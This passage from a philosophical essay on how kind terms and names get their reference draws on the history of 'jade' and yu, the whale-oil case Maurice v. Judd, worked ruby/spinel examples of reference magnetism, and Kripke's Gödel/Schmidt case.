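Nephrite is a rock made of matted fibres of calcium-rich minerals. Jadeite is a sodium aluminium silicate (strictly, geologists call the rock it forms "jadeitite"). *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* (Barnes, 2018) gives densities of 2.9 to 3.01 grams per cubic centimetre for nephrite and 3.3 to 3.6 for the jadeite rock, so al-Biruni's method of weighing stones in water would tell them apart. Both are very hard to break, so a carver can't chip them into shape and has to grind them slowly with abrasives.

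People in northeastern China were making nephrite earrings by about 6000 BC. Jadeite came much later. Barnes dates commercial imports from Burma to after 1784, but small amounts had reached China long before. Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026), a republished article by the historian Sun Laichen, traces the names Chinese writers gave the stone. The first firm written evidence of it dates from around 1475, when they were already calling it *yu*, "green *yu*" and *zumulü*, from the Arabic or Persian for emerald. Over the next 170 years or so they used about ten names. In 1719 the historian Ni Tui called it *fei cui*, after the kingfisher, and listed it with the *baoshi*, precious stones such as rubies and sapphires, which the Chinese usually classed separately from *yu*.

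The most useful evidence comes from the scholar Ji Yun, who wrote in 1793 about changing fashions in gems. He recalled that in his youth people had not regarded the *fei cui yu* of Yunnan as *yu*, but now they treasured it, and it cost far more than "genuine *yu*", the nephrite from Xinjiang. (The republished translation reads "not considered as fei cui", which makes no sense. An editor updating the terminology probably replaced the word "jade" there by mistake.) An 1887 gazetteer from Tengyue, a trading town near the Burmese border, listed all its gems under *yu*, but these included amber and coral, so the heading is weak evidence of how people classified jadeite.

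The European word "jade" has a separate history, which began with the other stone. Spaniards in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica found people using a green stone to treat pains in the side, and called it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank". Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, relays the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that this stone was jadeite. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the New World sources had disappeared by the mid-seventeenth century, and Europeans "forgot the material but not the name". They gave the name to the stone in carvings then arriving from China, where the traditional material was nephrite.

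The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846, in a paper on what he called "oriental jade". After British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, more Chinese carvings reached Europe, and in 1863 Damour found that the intensely green stone was chemically different from nephrite. He named it "jadeite". In 1881 he discovered that the Mesoamerican stone was the same mineral. Europeans had first used "jade" for that stone, so his choice of name matched the original use by luck. His analysis didn't make people more careful. WEHD's *Jade*, a dictionary entry with dated quotations, quotes a mineralogy book of 1868 that describes jadeite as "passing under the general name of jade or nephrite".

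### Did anyone notice the difference?

Putnam brought jade into the philosophy of language in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He wrote that "the Chinese do not recognize a difference" between the two minerals, and that "jade" applies to both. He compared the case with his thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Putnam held that XYZ is not water, even if a visitor from Earth can't tell the difference, because people on Earth had only ever used the word for H₂O. If both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, he thought, there would have been two kinds of water, just as there are two kinds of jade.

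Joseph LaPorte objected that the Chinese were more like the visitor to Twin Earth. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), he argues that scientists who claim to have discovered what a kind word always referred to have often changed its meaning. Levy summarises LaPorte's account of jade in a 2004 review of the same title. For thousands of years the Chinese word referred only to nephrite. Craftsmen who met jadeite realised at once that it was a different mineral, and after a period of debate and uncertainty speakers extended the word to it, though they could just as correctly have refused. If that is right, a stone didn't need the inner nature of the old samples to become *yu*. LaPorte thinks such choices can go either way. Speakers extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones with much the same structure, but they kept "ruby" for red corundum.

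LaPorte is right, against Putnam, that people noticed a difference between the two stones. Ji Yun contrasted them seventy years before Damour did. But the dates don't fit a single decision to extend the word *yu* to the Burmese stone. Some writers were calling it *yu* three centuries before the bulk trade began, and long after them, in the youth of Ji Yun (born 1724), other people still withheld the word. The long run of competing names suggests uncertainty, but a debate about what *yu* really meant would have left different evidence.

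*Yu* also probably had not meant only nephrite. Barnes describes it as traditionally a word for beautiful stones that were worth carving. She also cites the geologist Wen Guang, who complained in 1989 that people had stretched a word once confined to tremolite, one of the minerals in nephrite, until it was meaningless. Wen and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic pieces that archaeologists had reported as *yu* and found that 204 were nephrite, while the other 64 were made of 21 other rocks and minerals. Those were the archaeologists' labels, and nobody knows what Neolithic speakers called the stones. Still, if *yu* meant "fine carving stone" all along, applying it to the Burmese stone did not extend its meaning.

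Levy questions how much follows from the shared name. If Chinese speakers mark the distinction at least some of the time, their calling both stones "jade" may be like our calling koalas "bears". Ji Yun's wording supports Levy. He contrasts *fei cui yu* with genuine *yu*, so *fei cui yu* could be a compound name like "sea lion".

Another response is to distinguish two notions of natural kind. People usually draw this distinction because "jade" seemed to be an ordinary natural-kind word until the 1860s and still behaves like one in many ways, although it now covers two minerals. Scientific kinds group things by chemical structure, so jade is not one. Common kinds group things in a way that supports everyday inferences and explanations, and jade may well be one. If a bowl is jade, it will be hard to break and somebody spent a long time grinding it, whichever mineral it is. Looking like jade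 is also not enough to make something jade, since people treat a glass pebble that passes for jade as a fake.

This gives a sensible account of how people use "jade" today. It helps less with the past, because we would need to know which notion a Chinese writer in 1475 had in mind. He was wrong to call the Burmese stone *yu* if he meant a chemical kind, but right if he meant a common kind. The same problem arose with the merchant who might have meant either "corundum" or "red gem".

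### Samples and what they are samples of

According to the causal theory, somebody introduces a word by applying it to one or more samples, in what philosophers call a baptism. Other people then pick up the word and pass it on, each intending to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. LaPorte, who accepts a version of the theory, gives the example of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In 1905 Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name for the species that a particular fossil belonged to. The name therefore refers to that species, and would even if nearly everything Osborn believed about the animal were false.

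The fossil was also a dinosaur and a big thing, but Osborn prevented confusion by specifying that he was naming a species. Presumably nobody did anything similar for *yu*. A nephrite pebble is a sample of nephrite, but also of tough translucent rock and of things found in rivers. Philosophers call the problem of which kind a sample stands for the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

Putnam had a partial answer, which Hacking (2007) explains in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*. Putnam held that two samples are the same liquid, for instance, if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. The important properties are normally structural, but carvers cared about toughness and polish, and jadeite is close to nephrite in both. Putnam could therefore allow *yu* to cover both stones without supposing that anyone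 had changed its meaning, though he remarked that Kripke hated this sort of talk.

### A majority clause inside the causal theory

Samples are often impure, and both philosophers allowed for this. Kripke suggested that "gold" refers to the substance that "almost all" of the items in the original sample instantiate, so a little fool's gold in the sample doesn't change what the word refers to. Putnam's condition for water is very nearly the majority standard, since it requires a liquid to be the same as "most of the stuff" that the speaker and others in the community have called "water" on other occasions.

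So the causal theory doesn't solve the problem of words that people mostly misapply. If 65 of every 100 stones people called "ruby" were spinels, Putnam's clause would make "ruby" refer to spinel, just as simple counting did.

A small sample can easily go wrong in this way. In 2012 Hughes and two colleagues bought white stones that looked like nephrite in Guangzhou's jade market and had laboratories test them. Of the seven pieces in their photograph, three were nephrite and four were glass. Suppose someone had introduced a new word by pointing at those seven. The word would refer to glass if a bare majority were enough. Under Kripke's clause, it would refer to nothing yet, because no substance makes up almost all of the sample. Kripke accepted that "reactions can vary" when a sample turns out to be this mixed. People might say that there are two kinds of the stuff, or drop the word.

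The Neolithic pieces are a less extreme case. Nephrite makes up 76 per cent of them, which is clearly "most" but not "almost all". The other pieces average about three per material, so no other material comes close to nephrite.

It matters even more which things belong to the sample. Kripke's clause counts only the original items. If these were nearly all nephrite, no amount of Burmese jadeite could change what *yu* refers to, and people who call jadeite *yu* are still wrong today. The original samples for the European word "jade" were presumably the Mesoamerican stones, so on Kripke's clause "jade" refers to jadeite. Damour was then wrong to call nephrite "oriental jade" in 1846, and every museum label that calls a nephrite bowl "jade" is wrong too. This is hard to believe. Putnam's clause counts whatever the community has called by the word, so what the word refers to can change as different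 stones are traded under that name.

The causal theory, at least in Kripke's form, rules out disjunctive referents such as "nephrite or jadeite", because the two minerals don't share an inner nature. This is an advantage over unrestricted counting, but "nephrite or jadeite" is roughly what most people now mean by "jade".

### When a mistake becomes the meaning

Gareth Evans raised a similar difficulty for proper names in 1973. According to the history he relied on, "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and thought the name referred to the island, and others followed him. Polo meant to use the name as his informants did, so the chain of borrowing leads back to the mainland. On the simple causal theory, everyone who has called the island "Madagascar" since then has been mistaken, even though the name obviously refers to the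 island.

Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people believe about Madagascar comes from dealings with the island, so the name refers to the island. On this view, each belief counts in favour of whatever caused it, even if the belief is false. A traveller who overestimates the island's size is still passing on information that came from the island. Dominance depends partly on the amount of information, but Evans gave extra weight to information that explains why speakers are interested in the thing.

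The European history of "jade" resembles that of "Madagascar". Most of what an educated European associated with the word in 1750 probably came from Chinese carvings, although the belief that the stone was good for the kidneys came from Mesoamerica. If we extend Evans's theory from names to kind words, "jade" had by then come to refer to nephrite through a mistake. The theory predicts that the reference of *yu* hardly changed in the eighteenth century, even as the Burmese stone overtook nephrite in price, because nearly all the lore about *yu* came from nephrite. Chinese writers had been praising *yu* for some two thousand years. The early lexicographer Xu Shen, for example, matched its lustre to charity and its hardness to courage.

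In Michael Devitt's theory, a word's reference depends on speakers' encounters with things, not on where their information came from. A baptism is only the first of many "groundings". Each time someone uses a word for a thing they are perceiving, they tie the word to that thing. A few mistaken groundings make no difference, but if most groundings come to involve something new, the reference shifts. During the shift, the word may refer partially to both things.

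What this predicts for *yu* depends on how long an encounter goes on counting. Suppose carvers handle $n$ pieces of nephrite a year for $H$ years, then start to handle $m$ pieces of jadeite a year as well, where $m$ is larger than $n$. If every encounter counts for ever, jadeite overtakes nephrite after $t$ years, where

$$mt = n(H+t), \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{nH}{m-n}.$$

Suppose encounters stop counting after $L$ years, perhaps because the people who had them have died. The nephrite that still counts then comes to $nL$ pieces, and jadeite overtakes it after $nL/m$ years. For example, suppose people encounter 100 pieces of nephrite a year for 5,000 years, and after that 1,000 pieces of jadeite a year as well. If every encounter counts, jadeite takes about 556 years to overtake nephrite. If encounters count for only 50 years, it takes five. If jadeite started to arrive in 1784, the change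 would come in 2340 under the first rule and in 1789 under the second.

These figures are invented, but any real ones would lead to the same odd result. A dealer who called a jadeite bangle *yu* might be wrong one day and right the next, although nobody in the trade had noticed any change. Partial reference makes the change more gradual. It also fits the use of *yu* for both stones better than a complete switch to jadeite would, because nephrite never stopped being *yu*.

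How speakers respond to learning of a mistake is probably a better guide than any of these tallies. People who learn that their "gold" is pyrite stop calling it gold, however long they have done so. Hardly anyone who learns of Marco Polo's mistake stops calling the island "Madagascar", and Europeans who knew of Damour's analysis went on calling both stones "jade". So once people who know the facts no longer want to correct a persistent mistake, it may have become correct use. By this test, the Burmese stone was not yet *yu* in Ji Yun's youth, and his phrase "genuine *yu*" suggests that the matter was still unsettled in 1793.

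### Whether earlier use settled the question

People's reactions are hard to use in this way because they may show what a word already referred to, or people may be deciding what it will refer to from then on. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical words have "open texture", meaning that cases can always turn up that their existing meaning doesn't settle. "Mother" is an example. Until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. They can now be different women, and the earlier use of "mother" doesn't determine which of them it applies to.

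In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* (2025), Schloeder argued that kind words cannot both have open texture and get their reference from a baptism. A successful baptism fixes an inner nature, and any new substance either has that nature or lacks it, so there is always a right answer about whether the word applies.

Schloeder's main example is lead. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some substances differed in atomic weight although no chemical test could separate them, as with radium G and lead. Soddy predicted that radium G should count as lead, and mentioned that his colleague Alexander Russell had thought it a different element. Both ways of speaking remained in use for about a decade, until "isotopes of one element" became standard. Schloeder found no sign that chemists had argued about what "lead" or "element" really meant. If a baptism had already made radium G lead, scientists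 ought to have treated this as something to discover. They treated it as a choice, and they were behaving properly as scientists, so no baptism had already made radium G lead.

A causal theorist could reply that chemists were free to redefine "lead". Radium G would have had the same chemical properties whatever they called it, so excluding it would have changed the word's meaning without getting anything wrong about the substance. Schloeder thinks this separates meaning from fact too sharply. But people redefine words for convenience all the time, and the lack of debate among chemists is fairly weak evidence that the old meaning left open whether radium G was lead.

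Lead causes a different problem for the majority clauses. Ordinary lead is a mixture of isotopes, and slightly more than half of it is lead-208. If we sort the samples by isotope, Putnam's "most of the stuff" makes "lead" refer to lead-208 alone, and Kripke's "almost all" gives no referent. Both clauses give the expected result if we sort by element instead. The clauses therefore work only after something else has settled how finely to divide the samples into kinds.

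If *yu* had open texture, neither the writers who used it for the Burmese stone around 1475 nor the people who refused to do so in Ji Yun's youth were mistaken. LaPorte reaches much the same conclusion while keeping the causal theory. He thinks the earlier use of such words was vague and speakers later made it more precise. Schloeder objects that open texture is not vagueness, since there was never, for example, a smooth series of cases from mothers to non-mothers.

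Counting true uses also leaves the question open at first. Carvers who have never seen jadeite have neither called it *yu* nor denied that it is *yu*, so "nephrite" and "nephrite or jadeite" tie. But if the rule is to maximise true uses, and it allows combinations like "nephrite or jadeite", the tie ends as soon as somebody calls a piece of jadeite *yu*. That remark is true on the combined reading, which then leads by one. The first trader to bring jadeite over the border and carelessly call it *yu* could therefore have settled what everyone else's word referred to, at least until somebody contradicted him.

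## Whales and fish: preferring the more natural category

The usual way to stop one careless remark from settling what *yu* refers to is to favor, before counting anything, the candidates that group things that are really alike. "Fish" is a good test case. English speakers called whales fish for centuries, and most people now think they were wrong. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil.

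### Maurice v. Judd

New York law required dealers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded, to protect the public from contaminated oil. Inspectors could impose a $25 penalty for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and an inspector named James Maurice sued him for the penalty. Judd argued that the barrels held whale oil, not fish oil.

The case came before the Mayor's Court in New York City at the end of December. According to *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator who taught natural history and chemistry at Columbia, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still claimed otherwise.

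The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but Richard Riker, the presiding judge, delayed his decision because he knew the legislature was considering a new bill. The new law limited inspection to fish *liver* oil. Riker reasoned that the legislature had implied that the old law covered whale oil, and he refused the request. Maurice resigned because his post was now worth too little to him.

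Riker's inference is fairly weak, because legislators can also narrow a law to correct a court's misreading of it. The verdict is also weak evidence about the meaning of "fish", because the jurors could have accepted all of Mitchill's zoology and still found for Maurice. "Fish oil" may have been a trade name that covered whale oil whether or not whales were fish, much as "balas ruby" may have been a trade name for spinel. And whale oil can be contaminated, so the purpose of the law applied to it too.

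### Were earlier speakers wrong?

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, holds that people who said "Whales are fish" said something false, and he thinks this is close to a platitude. On the alternative view, "fish" used to apply to animals that live in water, so the sentence was true, and English speakers later narrowed the word. LaPorte's account of scientific corrections would then fit "fish" too.

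Some evidence supports the alternative. The words "shellfish", "starfish" and "jellyfish" date from a time when people called almost any water animal a fish. Some people also kept calling whales fish although they knew the anatomy. Ishmael, the comic narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), mentions that whales have lungs and warm blood, unlike all *other* fish, and defines a whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". However, most English speakers eventually accepted that whales aren't fish, whereas people who learn of Marco Polo's mistake about "Madagascar" keep using the name for the island.

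Counting true applications favours the candidate meaning of "fish" that includes whales. Suppose that people in 1800 applied "fish" 1,000 times, 970 times to cod, herring and the like and 30 times to whales, and that hardly anyone denied that whales were fish. The narrow candidate, which excludes whales, makes 97 per cent of these applications true, while the wide candidate, which includes them, makes all of them true. Both meet the majority standard, but only the wide one meets the maximising standard. If calling whales fish was a mistake, it was confined to one kind of animal and nearly everyone made it. Weatherson's view therefore needs a reason to choose the narrow candidate even though it makes fewer applications true.

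### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis gave such a reason in 1983. According to Weatherson's paper on Lewis's theory of meaning, Lewis had previously believed that set theory, applied to possible things, was the only theory of properties anyone needed. On that view, any set of things gives a property, so belonging to the set of ten boats that the harbour visitor called "yawls" is as much a property as being a yawl.

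Lewis then came to think that some properties are more natural than others. Electric charge is presumably a perfectly natural property. Most other properties are natural to some degree, depending on how they relate to more natural ones. Being a fish is fairly natural, while being one of those ten boats is hardly natural. Lewis used the distinction for much more than meaning. For example, he held that the laws of nature are the generalisations that best combine strength with simplicity when we state them in terms of perfectly natural properties.

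Applied to words, this suggests that a word refers to whichever candidate does best on fit with use and naturalness taken together. Philosophers call this idea "reference magnetism", because it is as if natural properties attracted the words that people use in their vicinity. We can write it as a formula. Let $F(c)$ be the share of applications that are true if the word refers to $c$, and let $N(c)$ measure how natural $c$ is. Then

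$$\text{total}(c) = F(c) + \lambda N(c)$$

where $\lambda$ is an exchange rate that says how much fit we should give up for a gain in naturalness. The narrow meaning of "fish" wins if

$$\lambda \, (N_{\text{narrow}} - N_{\text{wide}}) > 0.03,$$

so even a low exchange rate is enough, provided that the narrow category is clearly more natural.

It isn't obvious which category is more natural. Animals that breathe with gills and swim with fins have a lot in common, and whales lack gills. But biologists who classify animals strictly by ancestry don't recognise fish as a group at all. Lungfish are more closely related to whales than to trout, so any group that contains an ancestor of both lungfish and trout, together with all its descendants, also contains whales. It contains people too, so Mitchill's comparison of whales to people is correct, but it wouldn't have helped Judd, because both would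 count as fish. Neither candidate is very natural by ancestry, though the narrow one, which excludes whales, is probably more natural by anatomy.

### Weatherson's argument

Weatherson's 2003 paper is mainly about the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers gave up this theory because of counterexamples that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In a similar and older example, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but most people say she doesn't *know* the time. Weatherson argues that this reaction might be a mistake.

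He begins by claiming that people can be wrong about what a word applies to even when they know all the facts about the particular case. People used to think that whales were fish, that Mars was a star and that the sun was not. Learning more about whales helped to correct the first mistake. But people could have corrected it by learning only about cod, herring and other fish, if they had realised that living in water was not the most important thing those animals had in common.

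Weatherson then gives four tests for a theory of what a word means. The theory should agree with people's intuitions about particular cases, have no unacceptable general consequences, describe a theoretically important category, and be simple. The first two tests measure fit, and the other two measure naturalness. The word refers to the property that does best on balance, so a theory can be right even if it conflicts with some intuitions.

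Weatherson says that a theory may be "reformist" but not "revolutionary", so it can conflict with some of our intuitions about cases but not with nearly all of them. The theory that everyone knows every truth is very simple, but it is hopeless because it gets almost every case of ignorance wrong. Conflicts with strong intuitions are worse than conflicts with weak ones, and a conflict is less serious if we can explain why people have the mistaken intuition.

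Weatherson argues that persuading people to use a word differently need not change its meaning, because highly natural properties are "pretty thin on the ground". A speaker's use of a word has to change a lot before another natural property becomes the best candidate for its meaning. Two people whose uses differ only a little therefore still mean the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong about the facts. In an example he borrows from Robert Cummins, if a child says that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect the child's politics. If the child says "It is fair that dreams are purple", we suspect that the child means something else by "fair". By this reasoning, Mitchill and a whaler meant the same thing by "fish", and the whaler was wrong about whales.

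The same reasoning might apply to "know". Justified true belief may be so much simpler than the alternatives that "knowledge" refers to it, despite the stopped clock case. Weatherson claims only that this is possible, and he takes seriously Peter Klein's suggestion that Gettier's cases show justified true belief to be a disjunction. Some beliefs are justified partly because they are true, while others are justified and just happen to be true. If these two groups have little to do with each other, "justified true belief" is more like "ruby or spinel" than like "ruby", and it has no extra naturalness to make up for its poor fit with how people use "know".

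Weatherson is right that a theory of meaning should allow for shared mistakes, but much of his argument depends on natural properties being rare. They may be rare around "know", but they are not rare among minerals. Every mineral species has its own composition and crystal structure, and a handful of gem gravel may contain several species of the same colour. A small change in how people sort gems by eye could therefore make a different natural kind the best fit for their words.

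The restriction to "reformist" theories doesn't settle the ruby case either. If 65 of every 100 stones people called "ruby" were spinels, the theory that "ruby" means corundum would conflict with most uses of the word, but not nearly all of them. Weatherson gives no threshold for how many conflicting uses are too many.

### Did Lewis hold this rule?

In 2003, Weatherson wrote that the theory owes "all its essential features" to Lewis, and many other philosophers also read Lewis this way. Wolfgang Schwarz later objected that naturalness has a much smaller role in Lewis's theory of meaning. Lewis published his theory of meaning before he had the concept of naturalness, and he never said he had abandoned that theory. It rests on the convention of truthfulness, and having such a convention is a matter of people's beliefs and desires.

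In his later paper, Weatherson largely accepts the criticism but still gives naturalness an indirect role. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, and so which beliefs an interpreter should attribute to people. The meanings of their words depend on what they believe and want. Lewis's theory doesn't connect naturalness directly to reference. Lewis did write that reference consists partly in the "eligibility" of the referent, but he was answering an argument of Putnam's on Putnam's own terms. He added that it would be better to start with thought and then turn to language.

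On this reading, "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb when an interpreter already understands most of a language and wants to know what one more word refers to, as with "fish" and "ruby". It can fail when an interpreter has to work out an entire language at once. Williams pointed out that we could interpret every English sentence as a claim about a mathematical structure, making ordinary sentences true and their subject matter very natural. Weatherson replies with an example in which O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. This would be strange if O'Leary had been talking about mathematics. Lewis's full theory rules out the mathematical interpretation because it has to make sense of what people do as well as what they say.

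The dispute matters for whales because it affects which kind of naturalness counts. Weatherson distinguishes properties that mark objective similarities and appear in laws of nature from properties that people can reasonably generalise about without special evidence. He thinks that colours do badly by the first standard but well by the second, and that only the second matters to meaning on Lewis's theory. A sailor can generalise quite well about where to find large sea animals and how to catch them. The wide meaning of "fish" may therefore be natural enough in this sense, even if whales and herring have little anatomy in common. If so, Weatherson's later account of Lewis weakens the case that the sailor was wrong. It also strengthens the case that "ruby" means "red gem".

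### What the rule does with rubies

The example in which people applied "ruby" to corundum 35 times and to spinel 65 times is a harder test. Suppose naturalness runs from 0 to 1, with each mineral scoring 0.8 and "corundum or spinel" scoring 0.3. The formula doesn't exclude candidates unrelated to gems, so the table also includes the property of being an electron, which scores 1. The last three columns give each candidate's total.

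| Candidate referent | Fit | Naturalness | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corundum | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.55 |
| Spinel | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1.05 | **1.45** | 3.85 |
| Corundum or spinel | 1.00 | 0.3 | **1.15** | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Electron | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **4.00** |

When the exchange rate $\lambda$ is below 0.7, "ruby" has the disjunctive referent. Above 0.7, naturalness excludes that referent, as intended, but "ruby" then refers to spinel, and above 3.25 it refers to electrons. "Ruby" doesn't refer to corundum at any exchange rate, because corundum is no more natural than spinel and fits fewer of the applications.

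Raising corundum's naturalness score from 0.8 to 0.85, perhaps because its chemical formula is simpler, would not give it the highest overall score. It would overtake spinel only when $\lambda$ is above 6, where electrons already score higher than both minerals.

Weatherson recognises that rival candidates can be equally natural. His example is "mass" in Newton's physics. Einstein's theory distinguishes an object's rest mass from a quantity that increases with its speed, and Newton's word could refer to either. Weatherson says the dispute over which one it referred to probably cannot be resolved. With "ruby", however, spinel fits better, which breaks the tie.

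Favoring more natural categories can also lead us to reject a correct interpretation. Rubies are only the red variety of corundum, and corundum as a whole is presumably a more natural category than red corundum. If we give naturalness enough weight, we will interpret "ruby" as including blue sapphires. The Arabic word *yaqut* did cover both, but English jewellers would deny that a sapphire is a ruby. Our interpretation can exclude sapphires only if we give naturalness little enough weight that these denials outweigh it.

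### The missing exchange rate

These numbers are invented, since nobody has proposed a value for $\lambda$ or a way to measure $N$. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, doubts that people can even rank candidates by naturalness. He asks which is more natural, justified true belief or true belief that comes from a reliable process, and can't see what further investigation would settle the question. He expects the problem to get much worse when the candidates also differ in how well they fit people's use of the word.

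A defender could say that we don't need an exact rate when one candidate is much better than the others. For example, any reasonable rate rules out the set of ten boats that the visitor called "yawls", because the set is so unnatural. A vague rate may be an advantage, because it is often vague whether two people disagree about facts or just use a word differently. Weatherson says that a theory of meaning should account for this vagueness.

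This is a fair reply for easy cases. In harder ones, we are tempted to choose whatever rate gives the answer we already believe. We could pick a $\lambda$ high enough to exclude "corundum or spinel" and low enough to exclude electrons, but the formula would then only reflect our opinions about what "ruby" means. With the values in the table, even a $\lambda$ chosen this way doesn't select corundum.

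### Simple curves and noisy points

Statisticians face a similar choice between fit and simplicity. They can always fit a curve with ten adjustable coefficients exactly through ten measurements taken at different points, but the curve often swings wildly between those points and predicts the next measurement badly. A straight line that misses every point by a little may predict it much better. The curve overfits the data, meaning that it follows the errors in the measurements as well as the pattern behind them.

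The essay *Biting Bullets* lists some of the standard protections against overfitting, such as testing a model on data that were not used to build it, and penalising complexity. One such penalty is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the highest probability (or probability density) that the model can give to the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than one. This is an explicit exchange rate, and statisticians have a mathematical argument for it.

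Weinberg applies the idea to philosophy, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson. His motto is "more noise means simpler curves". Experiments have found that people's judgements about philosophical cases vary with their order, wording and even font. In one study, people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had first read about a justified belief that was false. Weinberg concludes that justified true belief is still a viable theory of knowledge, although most people reject it in nearly all versions of the standard cases. He doesn't claim that it is correct, and he admits that philosophers don't yet have good tools for weighing fit against simplicity.

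The philosopher Timothy Williamson also worries about overfitting. His *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023) begins with a naive view of science on which one negative instance refutes a generalisation, however many positive instances agree with it. If we followed this rule strictly, one false report would make us reject a true theory. Similarly, if a single person called a whale a fish, that would refute the claim that "fish" excludes whales.

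The comparison works well when errors are scattered. In the example where the mistakes about "ruby" were spread over three wrong kinds, the candidate "corundum, spinel, garnet or glass" was like the curve that passes through every point. A preference for simple candidates excludes it, so corundum is again the best candidate.

Preferring simple curves protects much less well against systematic error than against random error. Suppose a thermometer's readings have random errors and also run two degrees too high. Taking more readings averages out the random errors but leaves the two-degree error. If the true temperatures lie on a straight line, the readings lie around another straight line, two degrees higher. The higher line is just as simple as the true one and fits the readings better, so no penalty for complexity will recover the true line.

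The 65 spinels are like those two degrees. "Spinel" is as simple a candidate as "corundum" and fits the applications better. Testing on new data from the same market doesn't help either, because "spinel" correctly predicts about 65 per cent of further applications and "corundum" only 35 per cent, while "corundum or spinel" predicts them all.

The whale case isn't noisy in Weinberg's sense, because nearly everyone called whales fish. If speakers had split evenly, depending on how one asked them, we might discount what they said about whales. As it is, the motto gives us no reason to ignore those uses. "Fish" can have the narrow meaning, which excludes whales, only if that meaning is sufficiently more natural than the broad one.

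Philosophical judgements may have the same problem. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, argues that many apparent counterexamples come from rules of thumb that almost everyone uses, often without noticing. For example, Mary is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. When asked where she was when she slapped him, people say "London". They assume that one step is too small to matter, which is nearly always right but could be wrong at the edge of the city. People who rely on the same rule make the same mistakes, so asking more of them doesn't correct the error.

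Williamson sees some hope. When a rule of thumb leads people to contradictory judgements, some of those judgements must be wrong, and philosophers may then be able to identify the rule and work out when it fails. But a buyer who calls every clear red stone a ruby never contradicts himself. To expose the mistake, somebody has to use a different test, such as weighing the stones in water, and other speakers have to accept that the result bears on whether a stone is a ruby.

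## Gödel and Schmidt: when most beliefs about a named person are false

A preference for natural categories doesn't help with people's names, because one person is as natural a referent as another. Suppose that most of what we believe about somebody is false, but that through coincidence or fraud those false beliefs are all true of someone else. If a name refers to whoever fits most of our beliefs, it refers to this other person. Saul Kripke described such a case in lectures he gave in 1970, and it convinced many philosophers that reference isn't determined by counting how many of our beliefs fit a person. Philosophers who still favour some form of charity have tried to avoid this problem by weighting beliefs by how firmly people hold them, or by counting only beliefs that amount to knowledge.

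### A vote among beliefs

Kripke's target was the cluster theory of names, which John Searle and P. F. Strawson had put forward in the late 1950s, around the time of Wilson's rule. As Kripke states it, a speaker associates a name with all the properties she believes its bearer has. If exactly one person has most of these properties, or a "weighted most" of them, the name refers to that person. Otherwise, it refers to nobody. This is a weighted version of the majority standard, although Jackman notes that Searle and Strawson did not, strictly speaking, require a majority.

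Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which means, roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers. Many people who know his name know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt really did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. According to the cluster theory, somebody who knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would then be talking about Schmidt when they used the name "Gödel". Kripke replied, "We simply are not". On his view, such a speaker is talking about Gödel and believes something false about him.

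Weighting beliefs can pick out the wrong person even when simple counting picks out the right one. Suppose a student believes that Gödel proved the theorem, that he was born in Brno, and that he worked in Princeton. In Kripke's story, two of these beliefs are true of Gödel and one is true of Schmidt, so simple counting correctly selects Gödel. But the student has heard of Gödel because of the proof, so that belief might be given more weight. If it has a weight of 6 and the others have a weight of 1 each, Schmidt is wrongly selected, with a total of 6 to Gödel's 2.

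Something similar has happened in real life. Richard Dedekind invented the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano later published a simplified version. Most people who have heard of Peano believe only one thing about him, that he invented the axioms. The cluster theory implies that these people refer to Dedekind when they say "Peano".

A cluster theorist could replace "proved the theorem" with "is the man people credit with the theorem", which is true of Gödel even in the story. Kripke thought this would be circular if everyone relied on it. "Gödel" would refer to whoever people credit when they use the name "Gödel", but to find out whom they credit, we would need to know whom the name refers to. The description works only for speakers who can borrow the name from someone who can identify the man in another way.

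The causal theory handles the Gödel case far more easily than the ruby case. Buyers in the gem market encountered spinels and called them "rubies", but nobody in Kripke's story ever met Schmidt and called him "Gödel". The chain of people who passed on the name leads back to the baby whose parents gave it to him. Evans's theory gives the same result, since even the false belief about the proof came from Gödel.

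### Asking ordinary speakers

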